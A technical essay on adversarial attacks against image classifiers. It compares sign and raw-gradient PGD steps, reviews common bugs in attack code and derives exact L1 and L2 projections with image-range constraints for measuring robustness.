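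The usual argument for taking the sign of the gradient is that it uses the whole perturbation budget. Under an L-infinity limit, reaching the highest loss often requires moving most coordinates to the limit, and sign steps do this in a few iterations however small the gradient is. Critics accept this point. Yuan and colleagues write that the sign makes full use of the perturbation budget, and *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* concedes that it provides a sufficient perturbation. The dispute is over whether an attack can use the gradient's magnitudes without leaving much of the budget unused.

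### Evidence on white-box strength

*Rethinking PGD Attack* tests this directly. It compares three seven-step attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255. One takes sign steps, one adds the raw gradient times a step size and clips after each step, and the third keeps an unclipped perturbation w in memory:

    w = w + α · (gradient of the loss at x + clip(w, −ε, ε))

The third attack computes the gradient at an allowed image, but w may exceed the limit until a final clip. For example, suppose ε = 0.03 and the raw updates to one coordinate are 0.10 and then −0.02. Clipping after each step takes the coordinate to 0.03 and then 0.01, so the much smaller second update undoes most of the first one's effect. Without clipping until the end, w goes to 0.10 and then 0.08, and the clipped value stays at 0.03.

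After seven steps, the sign attack had 86.9% of the coordinates at the limit and a robust accuracy of 43.19%. The figures were 59.1% and 44.54% for clipped raw steps, and 70.6% and 42.88% for the unclipped variant. The sign attack was therefore stronger than clipped raw steps and had more coordinates at the limit, as defenders of the sign step would expect. But the unclipped variant was the strongest of the three with fewer coordinates at the limit than the sign attack, so that share alone doesn't determine an attack's strength.

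The paper supports the budget explanation with a theorem for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. The gain from a step is at most proportional to the change in the perturbation, multiplied by a term that grows with the loss before and after the step. Because this is an upper bound, it limits the gain from a small change but doesn't guarantee a large gain from a large one. In the paper's measurements, the sign attack changed coordinates by an average of 0.0167 in the first step, compared with 0.0116 for the clipped raw attack. By the seventh step, the raw attack was making the larger change, 0.0048 against 0.0032, but this had little effect on accuracy.

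The comparison covers 19 combinations of network and radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Sign steps were stronger than clipped raw steps in 15 of them, often by a fraction of a percentage point. The unclipped variant matched sign steps in two and beat them in 17, by at most 1.15 points. All three methods used tuned step sizes, which may explain the small gaps. After clipping, a raw step with a large enough multiplier is much like a sign step, except where the slope is shallow.

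The advantage also fades in longer attacks. *Rethinking PGD Attack* replaces the first two steps of a 100-step attack from AutoAttack with unclipped raw steps. After those two steps, robust accuracy was 0.6 to 3.0 points lower than with the original attack. After all 100, it was lower by at most 0.33 points for ten of the eleven networks and equal for the other. This evidence suggests that the sign is a sound default for measuring robustness with many steps, and that the unclipped variant is most useful when the attacker can run only a few.

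Yuan and colleagues report larger white-box gains. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network in ten steps, using momentum, which adds a running sum of earlier gradients to the current one. When any wrong label counted as a success, the signed version succeeded on 99.1% of the images, which left almost no room for improvement, and the scaled version succeeded on 99.8%. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, scaling raised the success rate from 82.6% to 90.5%. The comparison may favour the scaled version, because they searched for its best scaling factor on separate images but list no step size for the signed attacks.

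### Evidence on transfer

A stronger attack on the source network, where the attacker computes the perturbation, need not transfer better to the target, because the perturbation may exploit features that only the source has. *Rethinking PGD Attack* measured both on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with ten-step attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. The figures are success rates, so higher means stronger:

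| Network under attack | Sign steps | Raw steps, clipped | Raw steps, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source, white-box) | 98.76% | 78.99% | 98.22% |
| DenseNet-121, undefended | 65.74% | 43.05% | 79.66% |
| VGG-19, undefended | 58.20% | 45.87% | 72.23% |
| WideResNet-28, robust | 17.41% | 17.86% | 18.88% |

The sign attack was slightly better than the unclipped attack on the source model but much worse on the undefended targets. Across two datasets and two radii, the sign attack was stronger on the source in all four settings, while the unclipped attack transferred better in all 24 comparisons.

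Yuan and colleagues also report better transfer without the sign. Their scaled attack with momentum fooled seven other undefended CIFAR-10 networks 3.1 to 4.2 points more often than the signed version. This attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the running sum, so images with tiny gradients still get steps of a useful size. The raw attack in *Rethinking PGD Attack* does not do this, which probably accounts for much of the difference between this result and the poor transfer of clipped raw steps in the table. Yuan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for better transfer, but it leaves out gradient normalization and clipping, the operations that matter most here.

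In transfer tests, *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* reports average gains over earlier attacks of 11.3% on undefended target networks and 7.0% on defended ones. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems, presents this method, direct scaling and the unclipped variant as responses to the same criticism of using the gradient's sign. Of the three, only the unclipped variant has been shown to beat a tuned sign attack on robust networks with white-box access, and the margin is small.

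### Errors in code and how they show

**Normalizing over the batch.** Attack programs process many images at once in one array, the batch. They must compute the L2 norms of the gradient and the perturbation separately for each image. If the code takes one norm over the whole array, the images share a single step and a single radius. For 100 images with equally large gradients, each moves only a tenth of the intended step, and rescaling gives each a radius of ε/10. With unequal gradients, the images with the largest gradients take most of the step and the others hardly move. Robust accuracy then rises with the batch size and falls when the program attacks the same images one at a time. Torchattacks avoids this by flattening each image into a row and taking one norm per row. Such code needs the batch axis even for a single image. Without it, the rows are colour channels, each channel gets its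 own radius, and the total perturbation can reach √3 times the limit.

PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. Taking the gradient's sign or normalizing it per image cancels this factor, but attacks that use the raw gradient need their step size adjusted whenever the batch size changes.

**Dividing by a vanishing gradient.** Dividing a zero gradient by its norm gives "not a number" (NaN), which spreads through the image to the network's scores. PyTorch's argmax treats NaN as the largest value, so it usually returns the first class whatever the image. On a balanced ten-class test set, about nine in ten of the affected images then count as successful attacks, which makes the network look weaker than it is. Checking that every attacked image contains only finite numbers catches this error.

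Libraries avoid division by zero in different ways. Torchattacks adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the gradient norm, while IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/utils.py* raises any perturbation norm below 10⁻¹² to that value before rescaling. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ shortens the step to half its intended length when the gradient norm is 10⁻¹⁰, and to about 1% when the norm is 10⁻¹². A nonzero gradient can also have a computed L2 norm of zero. This happens in 32-bit arithmetic when the gradient's entries are around 10⁻²⁵, because their squares round to zero, although the signs of the entries are still correct. Comparing the length of the first step with η reveals both problems, provided that no limit shortens the step.

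**Zero gradients in sign steps.** A sign step avoids the risk of dividing by zero, but it leaves a coordinate unchanged if its gradient entry has rounded to zero. With cross-entropy, this happens in two stages. In 32-bit arithmetic, the slope for the correct class's score becomes exactly zero once that score leads the others by about 17, because the class's probability rounds to 1. The gradient then still pushes the other scores up but no longer pushes the correct one down. At a lead of about 104, the remaining terms also round to zero, and the attack stops changing the image. An attack that began at the original image returns it unchanged, and one with a random start returns the original image plus its initial random noise. The share of gradient entries that are exactly zero at the original images reveals the problem early. A loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, such as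 the one Croce and Hein used, avoids it.

The 2022 version of *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* states that, in attacks that don't take the sign of the gradient, a slight numerical error can greatly change the rescaled result when gradient entries are extremely small.

An attack can apply its radius in the wrong units, because many networks expect standardized inputs, which are pixel values minus a mean, divided by a standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 that deviation is about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the attack applies ε = 8/255 to standardized values, the real change is only a quarter as large, or two grey levels, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. Converting the attacked image back to the original scale and comparing it with the original image reveals the mistake.

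Clipping standardized values to [0,1] changes the image far beyond the limit, because these values run from about −2 to 2 and the clip sets everything darker than average to the average. One can test for this error by running the attack with a radius of 10⁻⁶, at which accuracy should barely differ from clean accuracy. Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, sets no bounds on input values unless the user supplies them. Without them, its attack can leave the valid range and appear stronger than the limits permit.

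An L-infinity attack can work in standardized units if it divides the radius and the step size by each channel's standard deviation. McNeal and Ratan Murty's procedure allows this by using a separate radius for each channel. Under L2, the ball becomes an ellipsoid when the channels have different standard deviations, and ordinary rescaling is no longer the exact projection. Placing the standardization inside the network lets both loops run as written above.

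Drawing each coordinate of the random start uniformly from [−ε, ε] is right for L-infinity but gives too long a vector for L2. On CIFAR-10, its L2 norm is about 32ε, because the average squared entry is ε²/3 and there are 3,072 entries (3,072/3 = 32²). IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent* uses this draw for both norms but, for L2, then shrinks the result to the L2 ball, so every start is valid and lies practically on the surface. Without the shrinking, the first gradient would come from an image far outside the limit, and code that checks for a wrong label before the first projection could count that image as a success. Measuring the norm of the starting perturbation catches a missing shrinking step.

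A start on the surface is acceptable, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, and half of it lies beyond 99.98% of the radius. Torchattacks instead draws the length uniformly between 0 and ε. The resulting points are wrongly described in the code as uniformly random, but they vary more in their distance from the original image. Captum uses the correct formula for a uniform point in the L2 ball, but its array of lengths has the wrong shape, so for ordinary image batches the multiplication fails unless the batch size is 1 or equals the image width.

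Captum's L2 option has a more serious flaw. It changes the starting point and the projection but still takes sign steps. On CIFAR-10, a sign step of 0.1 per coordinate has an L2 length of 5.5, eleven times the usual radius of 0.5. The projection then shrinks the sum of the earlier perturbation and the new step so much that little of the earlier perturbation remains. As a result, the output barely changes with the step size, and nearly every coordinate differs from the original by about 0.009. Dividing the step size by √d gives the step its intended length, but its direction is still not the best one for L2.

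A linear classifier with two classes exposes most of these errors, because the largest possible reduction of the margin is known to be ε times the dual norm of the weights. Both attacks should reach it if every coordinate of the original image is far enough from 0 and 1. In a related comparison on linear networks with more classes, Stevinson and colleagues found that the cosine between their L2 perturbations and the theoretical optimum averaged 0.97 with 6 classes and 0.92 with 90, compared with about zero for random perturbations. Some shortfall from 1 is expected there because the formula for the optimum uses only one pair of classes, while the cross-entropy gradient combines all of them. With two classes, a cosine noticeably below 1 points to a mistake in the code.

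## Why the textbook L1 attack makes slow progress

Applying the same recipe to an L1 limit gives an attack that moves one coordinate per round:

    δ = 0
    repeat T times:
        g  = gradient of the loss at x + δ
        i  = coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|
        δᵢ = δᵢ + η · sign(gᵢ)
        δ  = nearest point in the L1 ball of radius ε

Adding a clip to the image box at the end of each round gives textbook L1 PGD, although Croce and Hein note in *Mind the Box* that PGD has an established standard form under L-infinity and L2 but not under L1. The clip causes errors, but the attack is slow even on the L1 ball alone, where a coordinate may move by up to ε.

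### One coordinate per gradient

A hundred rounds of the textbook L1 attack change at most 100 of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, or 3.3%. Under L-infinity, the first sign step changes nearly all of them. A round takes the same amount of computation in both cases, because the backward pass produces all 3,072 slopes together, but the L1 attack uses only the position and sign of the largest slope.

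Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call the attack inefficient for this reason, and Maini and colleagues agree. Tramèr and Boneh wanted an L1 attack for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images and therefore runs the attack on every batch. Their CIFAR-10 training took 80,000 steps, with 20 attack rounds per step under L1 because ten had proved too few. Each round changes one coordinate, so 20 rounds can change at most 20 of the image's 3,072 coordinates, or 0.65%.

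Slow coverage does no harm if the best perturbation changes only a few coordinates. On an exactly linear loss it changes just one, and a single step of size ε gets there. On a curved loss, the slope of a coordinate can fall as the coordinate moves, so it may pay to spread the budget. Suppose that each coordinate raises the loss by δᵢ − δᵢ²/2, so that its slope falls from 1 to 0 as it moves by 1. Spreading a budget of 12 evenly over m coordinates then raises the loss by 12 − 72/m:

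| Coordinates changed | Change to each | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 8.40 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 11.28 |
| 3,072 | 0.0039 | 11.98 |

Twenty one-coordinate rounds can therefore raise this loss by at most 8.40, and a hundred rounds can raise it by at most 11.28. A single step of equal size on every coordinate raises it by 11.98. The example favours dense steps because all its coordinates start with the same slope. Real losses lie between this case and the linear one.

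### Projecting onto the L1 ball

Clipping and rescaling don't give the nearest point of an L1 ball. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, derive the right operation, which they needed for training sparse models rather than for attacks. Given a point u, the task is to

    minimize   ½ Σ(wᵢ − uᵢ)²   subject to   Σ|wᵢ| ≤ ε

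If u lies in the ball, its projection is u itself. Otherwise the projection lies on the boundary, because any point inside the ball could be moved closer to u without leaving the ball. No entry of the projection has the opposite sign to the matching entry of u, since setting such an entry to zero would reduce both the norm and the distance to u. We can therefore work with the magnitudes aᵢ = |uᵢ|, find the closest wᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to ε, and restore the signs afterwards.

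A multiplier θ for the sum and multipliers ζᵢ ≥ 0 for the conditions wᵢ ≥ 0 give the equation

    wᵢ − aᵢ + θ − ζᵢ = 0

At the solution, ζᵢ is zero wherever wᵢ is positive, so every surviving entry equals aᵢ − θ. Where wᵢ is zero, the equation gives ζᵢ = θ − aᵢ, which is possible only if aᵢ is at most θ. Both cases fit one formula:

    wᵢ = sign(uᵢ) · max(|uᵢ| − θ, 0)

The L1 projection is a soft threshold. It subtracts the same amount θ from every magnitude and sets to zero any that would become negative. The cuts are equal because each further cut to an entry adds more to the squared distance than the one before, so the next small cut always adds the least when made to the entry that has lost least.

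If ρ entries survive, their magnitudes minus ρθ must sum to ε, which gives

    θ = (sum of the ρ largest magnitudes − ε) / ρ

To find ρ, Duchi and colleagues sort the magnitudes from largest to smallest and compute this threshold for each possible count j. The right ρ is the largest j for which the j-th magnitude still exceeds its threshold. For u = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and a radius of 1:

| j | j-th largest magnitude | Threshold if j entries survive | Does the magnitude exceed it? |
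|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)/1 = −0.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | (1.6 − 1)/3 = 0.2 | no, they are equal |
| 4 | 0.1 | (1.7 − 1)/4 = 0.175 | no |

So ρ is 2, θ is 0.2 and the projection is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The tie at j = 3 doesn't affect the result, because counting that entry as a survivor gives the same threshold. Dividing u by its L1 norm of 1.7 also gives a point on the boundary, (0.53, 0.29, 0.12, 0.06), but its L2 distance from u is 0.43, compared with 0.36 for the projection.

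The sort takes time proportional to d log d. Duchi and colleagues also give a version that takes linear time in expectation. It relies on the fact that an entry stays nonzero if the amounts by which larger entries exceed it add up to less than ε. In the example, 0.5 stays nonzero because the only excess over it is 0.4, whereas 0.2 becomes zero because the excesses over it, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to ε. The algorithm tests an entry picked at random. If that entry stays nonzero, so do all larger ones, and if it becomes zero, so do all smaller ones, so each test settles part of the list without sorting it.

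An older algorithm by Michelot computes the threshold as if every entry stayed nonzero, drops the entries that do not exceed it, and repeats until no more entries are dropped. Condat's *Fast Projection onto the Simplex and the l1 Ball* constructs inputs on which this takes quadratic time and proposes a variant that updates the threshold after reading each entry, which was faster in tests than existing methods. *A filtered bucket-clustering method for projection onto the simplex* (Perez, Barlaud and colleagues, 2019) later introduced an algorithm that takes linear time even in the worst case. The choice hardly matters for an attack on CIFAR-10, because sorting 3,072 numbers takes tens of thousands of comparisons, while one pass through a typical network takes hundreds of millions of multiplications.

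### After the attack has spent the budget

Once the perturbation reaches the boundary of the ball, any increase in one coordinate must be offset by decreases in the others. Suppose the perturbation is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) at radius 1, and the third coordinate has the steepest slope. A step of 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0), whose norm is 1.2. The projection then subtracts a threshold of 0.2/3, or about 0.067, from each nonzero coordinate, which gives (0.633, 0.233, 0.133, 0). The third coordinate keeps two thirds of its step.

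If the slopes are 0.5 and 0.4 for the old coordinates and 0.6 for the new one, the step alone would raise the linear approximation of the loss by 0.12. After projection the rise is 0.133 × 0.6 − 0.067 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.02, one sixth as much. In general, if m coordinates share the spent budget and all of them survive the threshold, a step of size η on a fresh coordinate gains

    η · m/(m + 1) · (slope of the new coordinate − average slope of the old ones)

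where each old slope counts as positive if the loss rises as that coordinate moves further in its present direction. The attack stops gaining once all the coordinates in use have equal slopes and no unused coordinate has a steeper one.

The step size also limits how many coordinates the perturbation can change at once. Maini and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models at test time with a radius of 12, a step size of 1 and 100 rounds, although they moved several coordinates per round. Suppose a one-coordinate attack uses these settings and picks an unused coordinate every time, as it would on the loss in the first table. The first twelve rounds set twelve entries to 1, which brings the L1 norm to its limit. The thirteenth round adds another entry of 1, and the projection then subtracts 1/13 from all thirteen, leaving each at about 0.92. The older entries keep shrinking as new ones are added. After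 33 rounds the perturbation has 33 non-zero entries, but in round 34 the thirteen oldest fall to zero, and the count then settles near 24.

The radius ε and the step size η determine that number. In the long run the entries are evenly spaced between η and zero, so they average η/2. They must sum to ε, so there are about 2ε/η of them. Further rounds replace old coordinates with new ones without increasing their number, and the rise in loss stays near 8.1.

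A smaller step lets the attack change more coordinates before it reaches the boundary of the L1 ball, but getting there takes more rounds. With 100 rounds and a radius of 12, the attack never reaches the boundary if the step size is below 0.12. At exactly 0.12, it ends with 100 equal entries, which is the best result possible on this loss when each of the 100 rounds changes one coordinate.

### Why a dense gradient step is not enough

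Moving every coordinate in proportion to its slope, as the L2 attack does, and scaling the step to L1 norm η can still fail to spread the perturbation, because the projection can erase small entries. For the earlier perturbation (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), with gradient (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and η = 0.2, the step leads to (0.8, 0.36, 0.03, 0.01). The projection's threshold is now 0.08, which erases the two small entries and gives (0.72, 0.28, 0, 0). As long as the gradient stays about the same, the third and fourth coordinates return to zero every round, and the first two hold the whole perturbation.

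When the perturbation is already at the L1 limit and all its nonzero coordinates stay nonzero after the projection, θ equals the average amount that the step added to the coordinates that remain nonzero. A coordinate that was zero before the step therefore stays nonzero only if the step added more than this average to it. In the example, the step added 0.1 and 0.06 to the two remaining coordinates, an average of 0.08, so the coordinate that received 0.03 returns to zero.

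A step that moves all coordinates by the same amount, the sign step scaled down to L1 size, does even worse. Once the perturbation reaches the L1 limit, the step adds the same amount c to every coordinate's magnitude, and the projection then subtracts it. The perturbation therefore stays the same in every round, unless the gradient has changed sign at a coordinate that is already perturbed or some gradient entries are zero. The equal step in the first table worked so well only because the perturbation started at zero.

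A dense step makes slow progress because most of its length goes to small entries that the threshold then removes. Removing them is not itself a mistake, since their slopes are shallow and moving budget to them from steeper coordinates would lower the linear approximation of the loss. If the gradient entries behave like independent Gaussian draws, the steepest of 3,072 coordinates receives about 0.15% of the step. With η = 1, it moves by 0.0015, compared with 1 for the one-coordinate step.

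Larger steps help with this, because the projection can reduce a long step to its largest entries. With the same Gaussian gradient, projecting a first step of L1 norm 120 onto a ball of radius 12 leaves about 530 non-zero coordinates. The step size then indirectly determines how many coordinates the perturbation uses. An attacker can also directly set the number of coordinates that one step changes, called the update support k, by moving only the k coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes.

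### An early comparison of update densities

Tramèr and Boneh tested steps of this intermediate kind in 2019. Their attack, SLIDE, moves a chosen share of the coordinates, those with the steepest gradients, by equal amounts and then projects onto the L1 ball with the algorithm of Duchi and colleagues. They tried several shares and compared SLIDE with the one-coordinate attack and with an earlier Frank-Wolfe attack by Kang and colleagues. The targets were undefended networks for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits with 784 coordinates each. They don't give the L1 radius for this experiment, but elsewhere in the paper it is 10 for MNIST and about 7.8 for CIFAR-10.

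Tramèr and Boneh ran each attack for up to 1,000 iterations and tracked the cross-entropy loss. They report that SLIDE, with a suitable density, "vastly outperforms" both alternatives on both datasets. They show loss curves but no table of final values, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap.

A Frank-Wolfe attack avoids projection altogether. In each round it finds the point of the ball where the linear approximation of the loss is highest, which under L1 is a corner, and moves part of the way there:

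    δ = (1 − γ) · δ + γ · (corner)

The result stays in the ball because it lies on the line segment between two points of the ball. Moving a fifth of the way from (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) towards the corner (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.56, 0.24, 0.2, 0). The old entries shrink in proportion to their size instead of by equal amounts, so none drops to zero unless γ is 1. But each round brings in at most one new coordinate, and the attack discards as much of the gradient as textbook L1 PGD does.

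Tramèr and Boneh offer a different explanation for the attack's poor performance. The fraction γ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds so far. This schedule suits problems with a single peak, but they believe that on a network's loss it gives the first few moves too much weight and could leave the attack at a poor local optimum. They did not test this explanation with another schedule.

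In this comparison, Tramèr and Boneh list only the loss for the one-coordinate attack, not the accuracy. Accuracy also leaves little room to tell attacks apart on undefended networks, since SLIDE, with 100 rounds and 20 restarts, left the CIFAR-10 network with 0.2% accuracy. The attacks may also have differed in more than density. SLIDE skips coordinates that are already at the edge of the image range and cannot move further in the gradient's direction, but the paper doesn't say whether the one-coordinate attack did the same. Maini and colleagues warn that without this precaution, a one-coordinate attack can get stuck choosing the same blocked coordinate. Most MNIST pixels start at exactly 0 or 1, so the difference could matter a good deal there.

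The derivation of the one-coordinate step assumes a linear loss. Tramèr and Boneh found that denser steps did better on a curved loss in a limited number of rounds, which does not contradict that derivation. Their evidence does not establish which density is best for other networks, radii or numbers of rounds.

The comparison also covers only one Frank-Wolfe attack. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tests several projection-free methods under L1, L2 and L-infinity limits, on logistic regression, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. It calls these methods promising and notes that more advanced Frank-Wolfe variants can improve attack quality and efficiency.

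## Projecting onto the norm ball and the image range together

Most attack code projects the perturbation onto the norm ball and then clips the image to [0,1]. The result always satisfies both constraints, but whether it is the nearest feasible image depends on the norm.

Let v be the proposed perturbation, meaning the current perturbation plus the step. The exact projection solves

    minimize   ½ Σ(δᵢ − vᵢ)²   subject to   ‖δ‖ ≤ ε   and   −xᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ

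In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein print this problem as a maximization, whose solution would be the farthest feasible point, but the solution they give is for the minimization.

### L-infinity and L2

Under L-infinity, the feasible set is itself a box, so clipping is exact.

Under L2, the coordinates share a budget. A multiplier μ ≥ 0 for the norm limit splits the problem into one small problem per coordinate, which is to minimize ½(δᵢ − vᵢ)² + ½μδᵢ² between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. This is a parabola with its lowest point at vᵢ/(1 + μ). If that point lies outside the interval, the nearer end of the interval is best, so the projection is

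    δ = clip(v/(1 + μ), −x, 1 − x)

If clipping v alone gives a perturbation of length at most ε, μ is 0. Otherwise μ is the value that makes the length exactly ε. Raising μ never lengthens the perturbation, so bisection can find this value. The initial interval can run from 0 to ‖v‖₂/ε − 1, because at the upper end v/(1 + μ) fits the ball even before clipping.

For x = (0.9, 0.5), a radius of 0.5 and the proposal v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, rescaling gives (0.3, 0.4). The first coordinate can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.4). The exact projection, with μ = 0.63, also has a first coordinate of 0.1, but its second is √(0.25 − 0.01), or about 0.49, which brings the length to the full 0.5.

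| Method under L2 | Perturbation | Length | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.412 | 0.640 |
| Clip, then rescale | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.5 | 0.590 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.490) | 0.5 | 0.588 |

Reversing the order, so that the box comes first and the ball second, nearly closes the gap here. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) says this order at least finds a feasible point. The point is feasible because rescaling moves every coordinate towards the original image, which is inside the box. This order also uses the full radius whenever the exact projection does. But it can pull a coordinate back from the edge of the image range even when the proposal went far past it. With x = (0.9, 0.1), a radius of 0.3 and the same proposal, it gives the perturbation (0.037, 0.298), whereas the exact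 answer is (0.1, 0.283).

Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, use sorting instead of bisection to find the factor η for which the perturbation ηv has length ε after clipping. They wanted this mainly for attacks with random noise, where clipping would otherwise make the perturbation shorter than ε. Let rᵢ be the distance coordinate i can move in the direction of vᵢ before it reaches 0 or 1. The squared length after clipping is the sum of min(η²vᵢ², rᵢ²), which is piecewise linear in η² and bends wherever a coordinate reaches 0 or 1. Sorting the bends by η² and checking the segments in order gives η directly.

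In the example, the bends are at η² = 0.028 and 0.391. The squared length rises with slope 1 up to the first bend and 0.64 from there to the second, so it reaches 0.25 at η² = 0.375, where the factor is 0.612, which equals 1/(1 + μ). The routine therefore gives the exact L2 projection when the clipped proposal is longer than ε. When the clipped proposal is shorter, the routine uses a factor above 1, which lengthens it. A projection would leave it unchanged, so the code has to check the length first.

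For iterative L2 attacks on photographs, rescaling and then clipping usually shortens the perturbation only slightly. Suppose that a fifth of the coordinates are at exactly 0 or 1, that the gradient pushes half of these out of range, and that all gradient entries have similar size. At radius 0.5, a single long step loses a tenth of its squared length to clipping, which leaves a perturbation of length 0.474. If the attack instead takes repeated steps of 0.1 with the same gradient, the length settles at about 0.499, because each step adds only a little to the blocked coordinates and clipping therefore removes little length.

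### Deriving the L1 projection

The image range matters much more under L1, where it cuts off every corner of a ball of radius 12. Even so, the exact projection requires only a small change to the soft threshold that Duchi and colleagues derived for the L1 ball alone.

The box always allows a perturbation of zero, so no entry of the projection needs the opposite sign to the matching entry of v. We can again work with the magnitudes aᵢ = |vᵢ| and restore the signs at the end. The task is to find the closest wᵢ that sum to at most ε and lie between 0 and the room rᵢ. With a multiplier λ for the budget, αᵢ for the upper limit and βᵢ for the lower limit, none of them negative, the solution satisfies

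    wᵢ − aᵢ + λ + αᵢ − βᵢ = 0

The multiplier αᵢ can be positive only if wᵢ = rᵢ, and βᵢ only if wᵢ = 0. An entry strictly between its limits is therefore aᵢ − λ. An entry is zero if aᵢ is at most λ, and it equals its room if aᵢ − λ is at least rᵢ. One formula covers all three cases:

    wᵢ = max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, rᵢ))

If the sum of min(aᵢ, rᵢ) is at most ε, then λ is 0 and clipping alone gives the exact projection. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the wᵢ sum to ε.

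Project-then-clip has the same form as the exact projection, a soft threshold followed by a cap, but it computes the threshold as if there were no cap. The threshold is therefore large enough to offset movement that the cap would remove anyway, and every other coordinate shrinks more than it should.

For x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), a radius of 1 and the proposed perturbation v = (1.0, 0.6, 0.5), the L1 norm of v is 2.1, so projecting onto the ball alone subtracts 1.1/3, or 0.367, from each entry and gives (0.633, 0.233, 0.133). Clipping to the image range then reduces the first entry to 0.1. Projecting exactly onto the ball and the image range together subtracts only 0.1 from each entry. This would leave the first entry at 0.9, so it is capped at its limit of 0.1, and the result is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4).

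| Method under L1 | Perturbation | L1 norm | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | (0.1, 0.233, 0.133) | 0.467 | 1.039 |
| Clip, then project onto the ball | (0.067, 0.467, 0.467) | 1 | 0.943 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 1 | 0.911 |

Clipping first again uses the full budget, but it subtracts the same amount from the first coordinate as from the others, even though the proposed change there was ten times the available room. Rauber and Bethge's rescaling also works for the L1 norm and gives (0.1, 0.491, 0.409) in this example. This is close to the projection, but rescaling never sets small entries to zero, so over many rounds it would produce much denser perturbations than the soft threshold.

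Researchers have derived this projection at least three times. *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao, 2010) derives it for sparse signals whose receivers can each handle only a certain peak strength. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on attacking several models at once, gives exact projections onto the intersection of the image box with an L1 or L2 ball. Croce and Hein learned of that result only after their own paper had been accepted. They added an algorithm with a bound on its running time and tested how the exact projection affects attacks.

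### Computing the threshold

As λ rises from 0, an entry first stays at its room, starts to fall when λ passes aᵢ − rᵢ, and reaches zero at λ = aᵢ. The sum of the entries is therefore again a chain of straight segments, with at most two bends per coordinate. Croce and Hein's algorithm sorts the bends and follows the sum down until it reaches ε:

    a = |v|
    r = 1 − x where v > 0, and x elsewhere
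    S = sum of min(a, r)
    if S ≤ ε: return clip(v, −x, 1 − x)
    λ = 0
    M = number of entries with 0 < a ≤ r
    for each positive value t among all a − r and all a, in ascending order:
        if S − M · (t − λ) ≤ ε: leave the loop
        S = S − M · (t − λ)
        λ = t
        M = M + 1 if t is a value of a − r, M − 1 if t is a value of a
    λ = λ + (S − ε)/M
    return sign(v) · max(0, min(a − λ, r))

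S is the current sum, and M is the number of entries that are falling. In the example, the positive bends are at 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0:

| λ | Perturbation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

At radius 1, λ = 0.1. At radius 0.8, λ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, where two entries decrease as λ increases, so λ = 0.1 + 0.2/2 = 0.2 and the projection is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3).

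The listing in Croce and Hein's paper has errors. It sorts the bends in decreasing order, although the proof describes the opposite order, and it swaps the two updates of M. At radius 1, the printed listing happens to give the right answer for this example. At radius 0.8, it gives λ = 0.3 and a perturbation of norm 0.6, which is feasible but leaves a quarter of the budget unused. A test that checks only for violated limits would miss this. A better test also checks that the perturbation's norm equals ε whenever the clipped proposal's norm exceeds ε.

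Sorting the bends takes time proportional to d log d, the same as for the L1 ball alone. A CIFAR-10 image has up to 6,144 bends. Das Gupta and colleagues avoid the full sort. In each round, they evaluate the sum at the median of the remaining bends to find which side the answer is on, then discard the bends on the other side. They keep running totals for the settled entries, so the work in each round is proportional to the number of bends left, and the total time is linear in d even in the worst case. In their tests, projecting a vector with a million non-zero entries took about 0.22 seconds.

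Shirian and colleagues find λ by bisection instead. Their code also accepts a tighter cap on each coordinate, since a cap only changes the limits of the intervals. Bisection handles a whole batch of images with simple array operations. It narrows λ to a small range rather than an exact value, so the code should return the upper end of that range, where the norm is at most ε.

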